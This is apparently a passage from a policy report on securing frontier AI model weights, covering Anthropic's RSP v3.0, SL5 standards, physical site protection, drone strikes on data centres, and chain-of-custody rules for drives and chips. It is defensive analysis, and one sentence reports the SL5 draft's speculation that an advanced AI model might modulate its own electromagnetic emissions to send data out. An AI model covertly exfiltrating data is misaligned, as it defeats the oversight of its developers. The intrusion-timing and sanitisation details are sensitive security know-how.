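Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) listed the safeguards that each level of capability would require and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment and made SL4 an industry-wide recommendation, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This weakened Anthropic's commitments about future models, but GovAI says the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

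When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone, and cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the current policy, Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

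Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has a model that passes the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is probably the most likely situation.

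An earlier change may matter more for staff security. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security must stop. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a trick that defeats the safeguards is more likely to lead to this than a theft is. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway. But one employee is enough to steal a model and could then publish it.

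The newer recommendations for automated research do cover malicious insiders, even those with the highest access. Anthropic plans to use AI to search its development logs for suspicious behaviour by staff. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page that it had started the ambitious security research projects it had promised.

Outside reviewers have found company frameworks vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores cover risk management as a whole, so they don't rank the companies' security, and they predate the 2026 versions of the frameworks. But the study's criticism of phrases such as "as appropriate" still applies, because an outsider can't easily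 tell whether a company has broken a promise worded that way.

### What level companies have reached

Public estimates of frontier companies' security levels are scarce. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, put most of these companies between finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She thought a few might be starting on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind. This was her own judgement from working with the companies, and she also runs a project to raise their security levels. She pointed out that none of them states its level publicly.

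The estimate is well over a year old, and companies have added protections since. The Hacktron break-in at OpenAI is a reason not to assume too much progress, but RAND's levels measure how well companies protect the weights, which they may protect much better than the code.

No one claims to have reached SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology says that current best practice falls short of it and that, on the default path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it. A company could settle much of the uncertainty about the lower levels by letting an independent team test its site and publish the level it found.

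### How much a theft would change

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that the government should treat the riskiest AI projects more like nuclear facilities than ordinary companies, because secure sites take years to build while models improve within months. He says China could gain "a strategic monopoly on global power" if it developed advanced artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks) before the United States, and that theft or sabotage could help it do so. A stolen model would also lose its safeguards, which adds to the case for very strong security.

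Arnold gives more evidence for the claim that Chinese spies want American technology than for the claim that one stolen model would make a decisive difference. Sceptics of heavy security mostly dispute the second claim.

Their simplest argument is that models with published weights trail the best closed ones by only months. If a free model of equal strength appears six months after a theft, the thief has gained only about six months of earlier access. Google DeepMind accepts a version of this argument, saying that extra security has limited benefit when publicly available models can do the same things.

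But a six-month lead may come to represent a larger gap. Anthropic gives an example in which more computing power and better algorithms together produce a ninefold gain each year. If AI research doubled the rate of progress, the yearly gain would be 81-fold, and a six-month lead would grow from a factor of three to a factor of nine. The important factors are how far open models trail on dangerous abilities, which could differ from the gap on general tests, and whether their developers will keep publishing them.

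Another argument is that rivals can imitate a model through normal access, by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers. If this method, called distillation, transfers most of a model's ability, securing the weights protects less than it seems to. Experiments could measure how close such a copy gets to the original on difficult tasks and how many answers it needs. The argument is weakest for models that a company uses only internally, the kind SL5 is mainly for, because outsiders have no answers to train on.

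A thief also needs computing power, but how much this protects the developer depends on what the thief wants. Someone seeking advice on a weapon may need only one running copy, while automating AI research would take many copies and a lot of chips for experiments. Google DeepMind's worst case is therefore an attacker "with adequate computational resources". It also expects faster research to come partly from the tools and working methods around a model, which a thief who took only the weights would lack. Judging the protection requires knowing how many chips a likely thief controls and how many the intended use needs, and a large state may not stay short of chips for long.

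Thiergart responds to the claim that China is catching up anyway by arguing that sabotage then becomes the greater danger. Evenly matched countries have more reason to damage each other's work, and losing even a few weeks could matter if AI research is speeding up quickly. She admits that nobody knows how long a sabotaged company would take to recover. A company could learn part of the answer by practising recovery from damaged machines and altered checkpoints. Her argument is a good reason to make a site resilient, but not to accept the drawbacks of secrecy.

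### What security costs in speed

Security slows research by limiting who people can talk to, which tools they can use and where they can work. Google DeepMind repeatedly cites "costs to innovation" when it recommends lower security levels. Thiergart, who wants SL5, agrees that government-style compartments would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She says that US security clearances take too long for the industry, that many important technical staff are not citizens, and that few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert.

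The SL5 standard reduces some of these burdens by allowing protected offices in cities such as San Francisco to connect to distant data centres, but it can't remove all of them. An SL5 network has no connection to the outside, and Thiergart lists as an open question whether a company could keep running a model at SL5 at all. A company that relies on sales to pay for its next training run may not be able to withhold its best model from customers.

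People on both sides are mostly guessing how large the slowdown would be. A company could measure it by moving one research team into the stricter environment for three months and comparing its output with that of a similar team. The objection would look weak if the team lost 5 percent of its output, but if it lost half, a company could lose its lead to a rival even if nothing were stolen.

### Whether any defence can stop a state

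Some security practitioners think no company can keep a file in daily use safe from a state that makes stealing it a top priority. RAND's cautious definition of SL5 allows for this doubt. Sceptics also expect companies to resist real isolation, adopt something weaker and call it SL5.

The usual reply is that making an attack slower and more expensive is worthwhile even if the attacker eventually succeeds. Thiergart says companies can make attacks "a lot more expensive", without promising to keep states out. Suppose a state has a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights in any given month, and better security cuts that to 2 percent. The chance that the weights are still safe after two years rises from 8 to 62 percent. If the model is valuable for only six months before better ones replace it, the chance that the weights stay safe for that long rises from 53 to 89 percent. These figures are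 invented, but they show how a defence that would eventually fail can still be likely to protect the weights while they are valuable.

Sites also have reason to defend against weaker attackers, even if they may be unable to stop states. The case for SL3 hardly depends on whether they can, because SL3 is meant to stop criminals and dishonest employees, who have far smaller budgets.

For SL4 and SL5, the deciding evidence would be a realistic test attack by a skilled team, with a record of how long it took and what it cost. A site that withstands a $10 million operation but not a $100 million one has made theft ten times as expensive, and even a large state can pay for only a limited number of operations of that size. If a few people can defeat the site's security within a week, the developer should fix it before training anything more dangerous there, and plan what to do if the weights have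 already been stolen.

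## Building the site and controlling entry

A skilled crew with enough time and tools can cut through any fence, door or wall. The barriers at a training site therefore only have to delay intruders until guards arrive, and they can't do that unless an alarm has already alerted the guards. Each layer, from the fence to the rack, has to deter, detect or delay intruders, and most layers have to do more than one of these.

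### How long the guards have

The time an intruder spends getting past barriers counts as delay only after the first alarm. Suppose an intruder needs two minutes for each of four steps: getting over the fence and across the grounds, forcing the building entrance, crossing the controlled area inside, and breaking into the protected room and opening a rack. These times are invented, but the calculation is the same with real ones.

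| Where the first alarm goes off | Barriers still ahead | Guards who need 5 minutes | Guards who need 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 8 minutes | 3 minutes early | 7 minutes late |
| Building entrance | 6 minutes | 1 minute early | 9 minutes late |
| Controlled area | 4 minutes | 1 minute late | 11 minutes late |
| Room door | 2 minutes | 3 minutes late | 13 minutes late |

Guards who take five minutes to respond will stop an intruder who sets off an alarm at the fence, but not one who is first noticed at the room door. Cameras at the fence can help guards check whether an alarm is real, because walking over to check may use up their three spare minutes.

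Guards who take five minutes to respond will arrive in time only if an alarm goes off at the fence or the building entrance. If each of those layers detects 80 percent of intruders, and they fail independently, 96 percent of intruders will set off at least one of the two alarms. An attacker who hacks a shared alarm system could silence both, so the two layers should not depend on the same controller. The alarms should also reach someone away from the site, because attackers can incapacitate a guard, as they did in the Chicago break-in.

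Guards who arrive late may still catch a thief, who has to get out with whatever they took, but they are much less useful against a saboteur, who only needs to reach the rack.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its response times and most of its building rules from U.S. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). ICD 705 sets uniform physical and technical requirements for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, called SCIFs. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if staff leave secret material out in the room ("open storage"), and within 15 if staff lock it in approved containers whenever the room is empty ("closed storage"), because the containers delay an intruder. Staff can't lock a running server in a safe overnight, so a room full of servers looks much more like open storage.

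The construction manual for these rooms, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), allows the official who approves a room to extend the response time to a maximum of 15 minutes if the site has outer layers that make early detection more likely. A single layer can be enough, such as a fenced compound with a controlled gate. In the example above, a site that met the rule through this exception would still lose its rack, even with an alarm on the fence. A training site should therefore calculate its own times and not rely on the exception.

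### The land and the fence

The developer decides much of a site's security when it buys the land. Distance between the fence and the building gives guards more time to respond and weakens any signal that leaks from the machines. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center considers it critical to identify who else occupies the same and adjacent buildings. A neighbour may be used to spy on the site, or may itself be a target for attack. One data centre of the Russian technology company Yandex, at Sasovo, is on the grounds of a machine-tool plant whose customers include defence firms. After a reported drone attack on the site in 2026, it was unclear whether the attackers had meant to hit the data centre or the plant, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*.

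Developers choose land mainly for its electricity, cooling and network connections, and few places have enough of all three. Some will build abroad, where American rules require SCIFs (secure facilities for handling classified intelligence) to have at least one outer layer of security because the threat is greater.

The fence deters trespassers and thieves looking for an easy target. Against a professional team, it mainly helps detect the intrusion, which requires sensors along its whole length and someone watching them. Vehicle barriers keep a truck or a bomb away from the walls.

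### The building and the controlled area

At the building entrance, staff check identities and separate visitors and deliveries from everyone else. In the example, this is the last layer where an alarm still gives the guards enough time to respond, so it needs solid doors as well as a reception desk.

A controlled area of corridors and ordinary offices surrounds the protected rooms. The SL5 draft calls space like this a Black Zone if nothing in it has a network path to protected information. A Black Zone can be in the same building as a Red Zone, the hardened area that must contain every system with such a path. The controlled area does little to delay intruders, but an alarm there can detect them before they try to breach the Red Zone wall. The area also makes it easier to notice an employee who has no reason to be nearby.

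### The Red Zone

The SL5 draft requires the walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone to form one continuous barrier. Many offices and data centres have raised floors and hanging ceilings, and an ordinary partition that stops at the ceiling tiles leaves a crawl space above it. SCIF walls therefore run from the true floor to the true ceiling. Every duct, pipe and cable that crosses the barrier also needs protection, and a data hall has far more of these than an office.

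The draft bans windows except where safety codes require them. Those windows may not open and must block radio signals and outside views. The draft also requires soundproofing (Sound Group 3 or 4 in the government's ratings). Soundproofing would not have helped with the recorder at OpenAI, which was inside the room.

The standard SCIF wall is three layers of five-eighths-inch plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound-absorbing material between them. For open storage on a site without outer layers of security, builders add metal mesh or half-inch plywood. A vault needs at least eight inches of reinforced concrete, or quarter-inch steel plate where concrete can't be used. The SL5 draft doesn't specify which of these a Red Zone should have. Plasterboard would hardly delay someone with a power saw, so a room holding frontier weights probably needs something closer to a vault. Concrete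 is common in large industrial buildings, so it may add less to the cost than sealing and shielding the openings.

Sensors must cover every entry point, and motion detectors must cover the space inside. But motion detectors are useful only when the room is empty, and technicians may be in a large data hall at any hour. The draft bans meeting equipment, including cameras, from Red Zones, and a later version should say whether the ban covers security cameras. Without security cameras, the technicians would be the only witnesses to what happens in the hall for much of the day.

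### Getting through the door

Every entrance to a Red Zone must have a vestibule with two interlocking doors, often called a mantrap. A person enters through the first door, which closes behind them. The second opens only after the system has verified their identity and sensors have detected no one else inside. If either check fails, both doors stay locked with the person between them.

The entry check must use more than one factor, such as a card and a PIN. Someone can lend a colleague both of those, but a fingerprint or iris scan is much harder to lend. While Linwei Ding was in China, his intern used his badge at Google. Requiring a PIN as well would not have stopped this, because Ding could have shared that too.

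Fire exits make entry harder to control, since people have to be able to leave quickly. The SCIF rules allow emergency doors that cannot be opened from outside. These doors also need alarms, because an employee could open one to let somebody else in.

The SL5 draft requires two authorized people in a Red Zone at all times, so that nobody is alone inside. Anyone without SenL-5 clearance, including suppliers' repair technicians and staff cleared one level lower, needs a SenL-5 escort for the whole visit, and what they do must be logged. Together, these rules seem to require two cleared employees for every visiting technician. Keeping a pair on duty around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time people, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave.

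Requiring two people to be present means that a dishonest employee must either recruit a colleague or act while the colleague isn't looking. The rule is weaker if the same two people always work together. It also provides little protection, beyond a record of who was present, if an escort doesn't understand the work well enough to tell a replacement part from a listening device.

The vestibule can also conflict with the two-person rule. If it admits one person at a time, the first person through is briefly alone in the room. A site could solve this by keeping the racks locked until the system has counted two people in, and locking them again before either leaves.

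### Signals that leak through walls

A machine can leak encryption keys through its electromagnetic emissions and through its power use, which varies with the calculation. The US government calls protection against such leaks TEMPEST. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based partly on input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, concludes that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against them. Independent researchers can't easily check this because manufacturers keep the designs secret.

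Under the government's rules, a specialist reviews the plans for each SCIF and decides whether it needs countermeasures. A SCIF may not need radio shielding if it is far enough from the edge of the area that guards can inspect. The stricter SL5 draft requires shielding around every Red Zone, as well as equipment that smooths the power supply so that nobody can read the computation from the power line outside.

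Racks that process the most sensitive models, inside the weight enclaves, need a second shield of their own. It must weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Every 10 decibels cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten, so 100 decibels leaves one ten-billionth of it:

10^(−100/10) = 10^(−10)

A 60-decibel shield would let through one millionth of a signal's power, 10,000 times as much as a 100-decibel shield. The draft leaves open whether racks need the full specification or a reduced one would do. The choice could greatly affect cost, because each shielded cabinet still needs power, data and cooling, and every cable or pipe is a possible leak.

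The room already has a shield, so the case for shielded racks depends on threats that shield might not stop. A device hidden inside the room could pick up signals from an unshielded rack a few metres away. The draft also suggests that an advanced AI model might vary its own emissions to send messages out, but it cites no case of this. Developers should probably test on real hardware how much data a program can send this way before they buy thousands of shielded cabinets.

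The SL5 draft requires cables that carry traffic from a weight enclave out of the Red Zone to run through hardened conduit with alarms, even when the traffic is encrypted. The usual SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. The designers of a campus with several buildings should therefore plan its conduit before the foundations are poured.

### Power, cooling and building controls

A saboteur can do damage without going near the Red Zone, because generators, transformers and much of the cooling equipment usually stand outdoors, where the only barriers are the fence and the grounds. In the earlier example, an intruder reaches this equipment two minutes after the fence alarm, and the guards arrive three minutes too late. The equipment needs its own walls or cages, or guards close by.

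Some attackers can damage a site without entering it, because networked controllers run the cooling, power distribution, fire suppression and often the door locks. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* reports that the security firm Lava Labs ranked insecure facility-management systems sixth among ten data-centre risks. Lava Labs ranked mainly by severity, and it considers attacks on these systems easier to detect and recover from than the first five risks, such as firmware tampering. But AI chips run hot and close together, and the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that a cooling failure can destroy hardware as well as shut it down.

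Building controls should therefore be on a separate network, with no remote access for the vendor unless site staff open it. Staff also need to be able to run the cooling by hand and to practise doing it. Some attackers will try to tamper with cables, cooling units or power equipment before delivery. The American Security Project says that much of the control equipment comes from a few vendors with opaque supply chains, and that American companies buy circuit boards, optical transceivers and liquid-cooling parts from China.

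Attackers can also disrupt a site through the utilities that supply it. In November 2023, an Iranian group took over controllers at a municipal water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, forcing it to switch to manual operation. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside the network of a small Massachusetts utility that supplies electricity and drinking water. Neither attack targeted a data centre, but large data centres can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, often from small utilities with few IT staff. Storing one day's supply at that rate would take more than seven Olympic swimming pools, so a cooling design that uses less water is probably a better defence than a very large tank.

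Sites usually guard against such failures by duplicating equipment. A fully fault-tolerant site has two complete sets of power, cooling and computing equipment, but few developers would buy a second frontier cluster and leave it idle. Duplicating only the power and cooling is more realistic, and it works best if the two sets are far enough apart that one fire or explosion can't destroy both.

Sabotage can also cause damage beyond the site. An attacker who controls its computing schedule could switch huge jobs on and off, causing power swings of more than 100 megawatts that might set off failures across the local grid.

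### Attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centres. According to Mint's *Decoded*, the strikes damaged equipment, cut power and triggered the fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. In September, AWS said it was "unable to restore access to the resources ..." held only at two of the sites. Most customers had recovered from backups or by copying data that was still accessible.

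In October, drones hit three Yandex data centres in Russia, and Ukraine reportedly struck another that Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, was building. The Yandex sites held three supercomputers with American Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia will struggle to replace because of export restrictions. At Kaluga, a 63-megawatt site with more than 3,800 racks, the attack completely disabled several modules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*, nobody had confirmed that the data centre was the intended target. At Sasovo, Yandex acknowledged power problems but did not publicly link them to drones.

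None of these reports describes an attack on a site training a frontier model, and all the strikes took place during wars. The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* quotes Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who thinks it highly likely that data centres will become frequent targets. It also points out that strong security on the ground can't stop an air strike by a state. A company can choose a safer country and spread out its equipment, but it has to rely on governments for air defence.

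The threat in the United States has so far been cruder. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at outdoor equipment such as generators, though it doesn't say where, how often or with what damage. Companies have no general duty to report physical intrusions, so there may have been more intrusions than the public knows about. In an industry survey cited by the American Security Project, 61 percent of respondents named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 percent in 2024, but the survey measured concern rather than the number of attacks.

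The loss at AWS is the most useful of these cases for a developer. If every checkpoint is in one building, a single strike or fire could erase a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Keeping a second copy elsewhere prevents that, but under the SL5 draft the copy would need its own equally protected enclave.

### What ordinary data-centre standards leave out

Commercial data centres already follow security standards, and customers often ask for proof. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) examined how well the most widely used standards fit a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. These standards include NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, a common type of audit for service companies.

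The study found that the standards work well for the ordinary data centres they were written for, and that many of their controls also apply to training sites. Their physical protections fall short when the attacker is a state. Outside classified settings, data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against electromagnetic leaks. Physical attacks and attacks on power and cooling controls also matter more than for an ordinary business. Developers must either treat a training site like any other data centre or invent their own rules.

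Part of the problem is which controls companies choose. SP 800-53 includes a control for emissions, and the SL5 draft builds on it, but a company can hold a respectable certificate without shielding a single room. A certificate is therefore decent evidence that a site keeps out casual intruders, but very little evidence of how it would fare against an intelligence agency.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting with the strictest standard set of SP 800-53 controls and adding the controls that AI training needs. The SL5 draft, which came out a month later, takes a similar approach, but it is voluntary and still at version 0.1. NIST's draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), leaves the perimeter, the building, and the power and cooling controls to a separate initiative, so it doesn't yet fill the gap in physical security guidance.

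### Rented, shared and fast-built sites

Many developers rent space or computing power, so someone else hires the guards and controls entry. Several companies may share a building, and BDO's *Data Center Dangers* points out that this brings more entrances and more strangers with a good reason to be there. The landlord's engineers also need access to the power and cooling, and a fault or an attack in another tenant's space can cut off both.

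The SCIF rules sensibly count outer layers, such as lift and stairwell controls, only if the organisation that owns the protected room manages them itself or has a formal agreement with whoever does. A developer that rents should at least have the right to inspect the guards' work, see the entry logs and refuse entry to particular contractors. For SL5 it would probably need a whole building. The draft doesn't yet specify how far Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression, or whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

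Building quickly makes a site harder to secure. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants security plans agreed before anyone draws up construction plans, orders materials or signs contracts. It also prefers to have American companies do the work with American citizens, with identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections at the construction site. A device that a builder hides in a wall will already be inside any barriers added later. Data centres often open in stages, so one hall may be training a model while hundreds of construction workers finish the next. The SCIF rules for renovations require a physical barrier between construction workers and operations, and a training site should have one too.

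Prefabricated rooms may save time, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims to meet the SCIF standard may be inaccurate. IAPS says that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting, and sometimes the only option. It also expects companies to spend too little on security, because some of the harm from a theft would fall on national security and other companies.

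An accrediting official decides whether to approve a government SCIF. The SL5 draft instead gives that decision to the company's chief security officer or site security manager, who works for the people waiting to use the room. This is awkward when the developer is in a hurry, and the draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification is meaningful. Approval by an outside inspector with the power to delay the opening would be more convincing.

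### Offices whose staff need access

The SL5 draft allows city offices to connect to distant data centres, but the offices must meet the same requirements as the data centres. Any room with a terminal on the protected network is a Red Zone, which needs continuous walls, shielding, a mantrap and guards who can respond in time. All of these are hard to provide on one rented floor of an office tower with other companies above and below.

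Staff explain techniques to one another in offices, so offices need soundproofing more than the data hall does. Few people hold research meetings beside the data hall's loud fans, and the SCIF rules drop the acoustic requirements for closed-storage areas where nobody discusses secrets. An office needs the 100-decibel racks only if it contains a weight enclave.

The entry rule is a bigger problem. The draft reserves SenL-5 clearance for the small group who act as custodians of the weights, so the rule, taken literally, would require a custodian to stay with a SenL-4 researcher for the entire working day. If one custodian could watch five researchers, an office of 100 researchers would need 20 custodians on every shift. The draft sets no such ratio, and the rule may have been written with server rooms in mind. A later version could let SenL-4 staff work unescorted in office Red Zones that have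 terminals but no weights, and keep the stricter rule for the enclaves.

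## Controlling what is carried in and out: devices, storage media and hardware

Identity checks at a mantrap don't detect a phone in a pocket or a spare drive in a toolbox, so sites need separate rules for objects. Those rules depend on a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held an item, where it was and what condition it was in. For a server, the record should begin before delivery and end when the last part that could hold a secret is destroyed.

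*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (NIST SP 800-161; Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) recommends that permission to enter a room also specify what the visitor may do there, such as look, connect something or take something away. The guidance is meant for American federal agencies, but private companies can use it too, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies it to AI hardware.

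Many of this table's rules for Red Zones come from the two documents. The records and warning signs are mostly inferences from those rules.

| Item | Rule | Record to keep | Sign that someone is breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, cameras, wireless devices | They stay outside | Locker log, list of approved exceptions | A radio signal inside the room |
| USB devices | Staff use only numbered devices that the site owns | Who took each device and when it came back | A computer detects an unknown device, or a numbered one is missing |
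| Maintenance tools | Site staff test them first and control their removal | Serial number, software version, every use | The software has changed since the last test |
| Failed drives and chips | Nothing that may still hold secrets leaves | Serial numbers from installation to destruction | A drive is gone but has no destruction certificate |
| Encrypted drives carrying weights | Two people approve each trip, and the key travels separately | Seal number and time of every handover | A broken seal or a gap in the timeline |

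### Phones, cameras and USB devices

The SL5 draft bans wireless devices, microphones and cameras from Red Zones. It also requires staff to physically remove or disable the wireless parts of any equipment they install. Removing them is safer, because an attacker who takes over a computer may be able to switch a disabled radio back on. Watches and headphones also transmit, as do some hearing aids and insulin pumps, so the site needs a procedure for medical exceptions.

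Radio detectors can find a transmitting phone, but they miss a phone in flight mode or a recorder that only stores sound. Staff found the recorder at OpenAI during a routine check. Boyens and colleagues advise organisations to consider hidden listening devices when deciding how often and how unpredictably to search a building. Unpredictability matters because an insider who knows the search schedule can remove a device beforehand.

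The SL5 draft has no separate rule for USB devices, although Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists planted portable devices among the ways to attack an AI company. A complete ban is difficult because keyboards and mice use the same ports. A site can block unused ports and set its computers to accept only devices on an approved list. A malicious device can imitate an approved one, so the list will catch careless employees more reliably than spies. Handing out keyboards and cables from a sealed central stock at least removes the need for employees to bring their own.

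### Tools that maintenance crews bring

A repair technician may want to plug a laptop into a machine that the site has isolated from every outside network. Boyens and colleagues treat the laptop as part of the supply chain. They recommend testing maintenance tools before use and checking that any drive with diagnostic programs does only what the supplier agreed to. A tool that leaves the site could come back with malware or be replaced by a counterfeit, so staff should authorise and track every removal.

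For a Red Zone, the simplest arrangement is for the site to own a full set of tools and for the crew to bring none. Suppliers may resist because their diagnostic software is proprietary, so it is worth settling this in the purchase contract. If a crew does bring tools, the escort should count them on the way in and out. An extra item on the way out suggests theft, but a missing one may be worse because it could still be inside and connected to equipment.

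When equipment has to go off site for repair, Boyens and colleagues recommend that the owner remove its data first, check the repair shop's security, and test the equipment for malicious additions before reconnecting it.

### Failed drives and returned chips

The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, finalized that September, describes three ways to remove data from a drive. Clearing overwrites the storage that a user can reach, which stops only simple attempts at recovery. Purging makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory and may leave the drive usable. Destroying gives the same protection as purging but ruins the drive.

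Clearing is too weak for a site that expects attacks by states, because flash drives have spare capacity that ordinary commands can't reach. In one of NIST's examples, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of storage but the user sees only 900, and old data may remain in the other 124.

The fastest way to purge an encrypted drive is cryptographic erase, which deletes the key and typically takes a fraction of a second. It works only if the drive encrypted the data from the start and no copy of the key survives in a backup. A failed drive may not respond to the command, and then the only option may be to destroy it. Shooting a hole through it may leave readable data behind. Because modern drives store data so densely, NIST advises against shredding or pulverising them unless their data is in the lowest security categories. Staff therefore have to disintegrate, melt or burn drives with more sensitive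 data.

Chips are harder to deal with because the manufacturer may want them back. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power, but the board may also have small memories that keep theirs. Before buying, the developer can ask for a statement of volatility, which identifies the parts that keep sensitive data. NIST warns that vendors word these statements differently, so they are hard to compare.

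NIST considers a part to be outside the owner's control once it is sent back for a warranty exchange and won't be returned. It considers a part repaired on site, under the owner's supervision, to be still within the owner's control. The contract should therefore let the developer keep failed parts without losing the refund, or have the manufacturer diagnose them on site. Without such a term, the developer must choose between paying for a replacement and risking a leak each time a board fails.

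Boyens and colleagues also recommend tracking how often components fail and sharing the results with suppliers. The same records can help detect theft. If one technician reports far more dead drives than colleagues who do the same work, the technician may be reporting working drives as dead in order to steal them.

### Moving weights on encrypted drives

The outgoing data limit is meant to make copying the weights over the network too slow to be worthwhile. The SL5 draft allows larger transfers only on encrypted physical media, so an approved drive is the most direct way around the limit. Two people must authorize operations on the weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. Beyond that, the draft specifies only "appropriate physical safeguards" during transport.

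A sensible procedure would start with a numbered seal on the case and a hash of the encrypted data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The sender would release the decryption key only after the receiving site confirmed that the seal and hash were correct. The receiving site would then erase the drive and return it to the inventory.

A correct hash doesn't prove that nobody copied the drive, because reading data leaves it unchanged. At 5 gigabytes a second, a thief could copy 10 terabytes in about 33 minutes. An unexplained hour in the courier's journey therefore needs investigation, even if the drive arrives in perfect condition. The thief can't read the encrypted copy without the key, but can store it and try to steal the key later.

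Frequent deliveries would make these checks harder to maintain. The draft speculatively suggests training one model at several sites by exchanging updates on physical media every day. Two sites that each sent the other a drive daily would make 730 deliveries a year, and staff who have seen hundreds of intact seals may stop reading the numbers on them.

### A failed server leaves the site

Suppose a server with eight accelerators and ten drives fails inside a weight enclave, and the developer wants to recycle the metal case.

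An engineer fills in a removal request, copying the 18 serial numbers from the installation record. If the engineer copied them from the machine instead, an already swapped drive would match the list. A weight custodian and the site security manager sign the request. Two authorized people then take out the parts and compare each serial number with the list.

They erase the keys on any drives that still respond, then disintegrate all ten inside the Red Zone. They also destroy the accelerators, the main board and the network cards, unless the security manager has written evidence that a part keeps no sensitive data. Nobody can count drives from the fragments, so both witnesses count the drives as they go into the machine and weigh what comes out. They seal the remains and sign the certificate.

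Because cameras are banned in the Red Zone, the case and the sealed remains are taken to an inspection room outside it. There, a guard who took no part in the destruction photographs the empty drive bays, the server's serial number and the seals, then signs for the exit and records the time.

NIST provides a sample certificate for media sanitization. AccountableHQ's *Where to Find NIST‑Compliant Media Sanitization Providers (Plus How to Verify Them)*, a vendor's guide, says the certificate records the method, the tool and its version, the device's identifiers, the verification result and the signatures. The site should record each drive separately, because a missing drive could go unnoticed if the certificate lists only "one server".

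Months later, an auditor should start with the installation record, pick some drives that are no longer in the racks, and ask for their certificates. Starting from the certificates would never reveal a drive that left without one. The auditor should also check that the signers were in the building at the time, that each drive was destroyed before it left, and that the seal numbers match the photographs. If the same two people signed every certificate, they had the opportunity to collude.

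RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends keeping camera footage and entry logs for 90 days, so an auditor who comes once a year could find about nine months of them gone. The site should save the relevant footage and log entries with each removal record.

### Choosing suppliers

Careful records don't help much if a server arrives with a hidden device inside. IAPS considers hardware and components made in China especially risky, but warns that products from elsewhere may be vulnerable too.

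The SL5 draft requires an inventory that lists, for each direct supplier, the contract, what the company provides, which project uses it and how critical that project is. The draft also calls for contracts to pass the same security requirements down to subcontractors, and for developers to investigate their suppliers' suppliers and those companies' suppliers. This will be difficult, since a company that sells cooling pumps may not know who made the chips in the pumps' controllers. A contract can at least require the supplier to name its subcontractors and report any change of factory, which is one of the events that should prompt an inspection.

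To keep out counterfeits, the draft calls for lists of approved bidders and manufacturers. For spare parts, Boyens and colleagues prefer the original manufacturer, then an authorised distributor, then an authorised reseller. Buying from anyone else requires a risk assessment, which should check whether the seller has a history of counterfeits or a criminal record. They also suggest keeping critical spares in stock where possible. Without them, a site that needs an urgent repair may end up buying from whoever can deliver the next day.

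Outside engineers who work on critical hardware or firmware also need screening, and the draft assigns them the same sensitivity levels as the developer's own staff. The NIST control this rule is based on includes getting a list of everyone authorised to work on the component and possibly reviewing who owns their employer. A small firm writing custom firmware might accept these terms, but a chip maker with thousands of engineers and many other customers probably won't. The developer may then have to rely on the chip maker's own vetting.

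### Specifying and testing the chips

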